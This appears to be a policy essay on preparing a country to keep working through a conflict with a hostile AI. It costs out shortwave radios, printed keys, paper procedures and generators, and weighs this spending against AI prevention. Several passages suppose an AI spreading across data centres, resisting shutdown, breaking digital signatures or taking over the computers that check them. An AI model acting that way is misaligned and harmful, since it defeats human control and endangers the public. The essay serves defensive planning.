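How useful a factory is depends on how long the fight lasts. Suppose defenders have *S* of something in storage when they place an order, and that deliveries start after a lead time *L* and continue at a rate *r*. The total available by time *t* is:

- *S*, until the first delivery
- *S* + *r* × (*t* − *L*), after that

For example, a country has 1,000 generators and orders more, which start arriving after 20 weeks at 100 a week. It still has only 1,000 after four months, but it has 4,200 after a year and 9,400 after two. The order makes no difference in a ten-day fight, but it supplies about nine-tenths of the generators by the end of a two-year one.

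During the 39-day American air campaign against Iran in 2026, US forces used about 1,200 Patriot interceptors, or 52 percent of the prewar stock, according to JINSA (2026), an American defense policy institute. They used about 31 a day, while factories were making fewer than two a day and half of those went to allies. Park estimates that restoring the stock will take three years or more.

The same campaign used more than 1,100 JASSM air-launched cruise missiles, but Park expects the Air Force to replace them in several months to a year. The Air Force had been buying nearly 500 a year for a decade, so earlier orders were still arriving. Steady orders over many years therefore give some of the protection of a stockpile and keep the factory and its workers ready.

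Authorities might deal with an AI in three known buildings in a few days, using only the switches, radios and contact lists they already had. A shutdown against a dispersed AI could last months, long enough for small generators, hand pumps and printed forms to start arriving. Missiles and large transformers would arrive in time only for a war lasting years. A transformer ordered on the first day might arrive two and a half years later, by which time half the servers in an unattended data center could have failed.

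Some goods are hard to stockpile. Untreated diesel deteriorates in about a year, so a country has to keep using and replacing its supply. Drone designs in Ukraine go out of date within months, so a country might do better to store motors and batteries and keep a few assembly lines running than to store finished drones.

Large transformers last for decades, but Gordon thinks a useful government reserve would be very hard to build because utilities order such different designs. He prefers simpler designs and help for small utilities to join industry sharing programs. Stockpiling has worked better for standard models. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reports that many American utilities stocked up on pole-top transformers in 2022 and 2023, and that the wait for new ones later eased because demand had fallen. Small transformers are also affordable. One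 that serves a group of homes costs more than $4,500, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection*, so a thousand would cost about as much as one Patriot interceptor.

### A worked example for ten million people

This example uses a country of ten million people with 300 municipalities, 100 hospitals and 1,600 waterworks, roughly the size and structure of Sweden. The goal is for all 2,000 sites to be able to communicate, recognize genuine orders and work by hand. The prices are round-number assumptions.

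| Item | Cost per site | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two shortwave radios with antennas and batteries | $6,000 | $12 million |
| Four field telephones and 10 kilometers of wire | $3,000 | $6 million |
| Printed procedures, maps and forms | $8,000 | $16 million |
| Two years of printed keys, with a safe and couriers | $5,000 | $10 million |
| A week's training for three people | $6,000 | $12 million |
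| A 100-kilowatt generator and a week's fuel, at half the sites | $60,000 | $60 million |
| **Total** | | **$116 million** |

The initial purchase would cost as much as 29 Patriot interceptors, or $11.60 per person. Four days of practice a year for three people at each site would cost about $7 million, and replacing keys, batteries and old fuel would cost perhaps another $5 million. If actual prices were all three times the assumed prices, the initial purchase would still cost only about $35 per person.

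The keys take little paper. If a site and its regional office each send the other one secret 50-word message a day, they need about 400 pages of keys for two years. Printing a copy for each end would take about 1.6 million pages for the whole country and cost less than $100,000. Most of the $10 million pays for safes, guarded presses and couriers.

The printed procedures may take longest, because an engineer has to walk through each plant and find out what still works when the computers are off. At three weeks per site, the country needs 6,000 weeks of work. A central team of 50 would take 120 weeks, nearly as long as the average wait for a power transformer. Staff at each site could finish much sooner by working at the same time, but they would be checking their own assumptions.

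This purchase wouldn't include food. Three months of grain for ten million people would weigh about 540,000 tonnes and cost around $135 million at $250 a tonne, before storage. Chlorine is far cheaper. Treating 15 liters of water per person a day, at 2 milligrams of chlorine per liter, would take about 170 tonnes of a common chlorine powder a year, which seven trucks could carry. Hospitals would also need medicines, and many would need generators much larger than 100 kilowatts.

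Orders from other countries could delay deliveries. The few companies that make shortwave radios could probably fill an order for four thousand, but if forty countries each ordered that many during the same crisis, most would get none for months.

### Whether to buy before there is an enemy

Radios, generators and paper procedures would also be useful after a storm or a cyberattack, so a government could justify buying them without believing in a hostile AI. Spread over ten years, the package costs about $24 million a year, including upkeep. When governments decide which roads to improve, they often value preventing one death at several million dollars. At $5 million per death prevented, saving five lives a year would justify the cost.

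At Puerto Rico's death rate after Hurricane Maria, a country of ten million would lose about 9,000 people. If such a disaster happened once every fifty years, which is only a guess, it would kill an average of about 180 people a year, and the equipment would have to prevent fewer than 3 percent of those deaths. Finland already makes similar purchases. It keeps many months of grain in reserve and pays for much of its emergency storage with a levy on energy.

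The objection is that the same money would do more good if it kept people from losing control of AI. The expected loss is the chance of a war with a hostile AI multiplied by the harm it would do, so reducing either by 10 percent has the same value, and the better choice is whichever reduction costs less. Prevention could protect every country, while a radio in a Swedish waterworks helps only the people it serves. Gruetzemacher also argues that only prevention helps if people couldn't regain control after losing it.

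This objection is strongest in the United States and China, where the leading developers are. At the same cost per person, the package would cost the United States about $4 billion, enough to pay 2,000 researchers and inspectors $200,000 a year for ten years. A small country has much less influence over those developers. It can support treaties and research, but it would need permission to inspect a laboratory in California. Buying its own pumps is within its control. The two efforts also draw on different people, since an engineer who maps the valves at a waterworks probably wouldn't otherwise be studying how to control AI.

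Preparation might make leaders more willing to take risks with AI because they think their country could survive a mistake. A few radios and pumps probably wouldn't have that effect, but a large, well-publicized program might.

The case for buying early is weakest for goods that have no ordinary use. Armies need missiles and air defense against human enemies, and a country should decide how many to buy on that basis. The printed keys are harder to justify, since digital signatures would be enough for most waterworks unless an AI had broken the signatures or taken over the computers that check them. A cautious government could first print keys for the hospitals, the largest waterworks and the regional offices, then print the rest if digital signatures began to look less secure.
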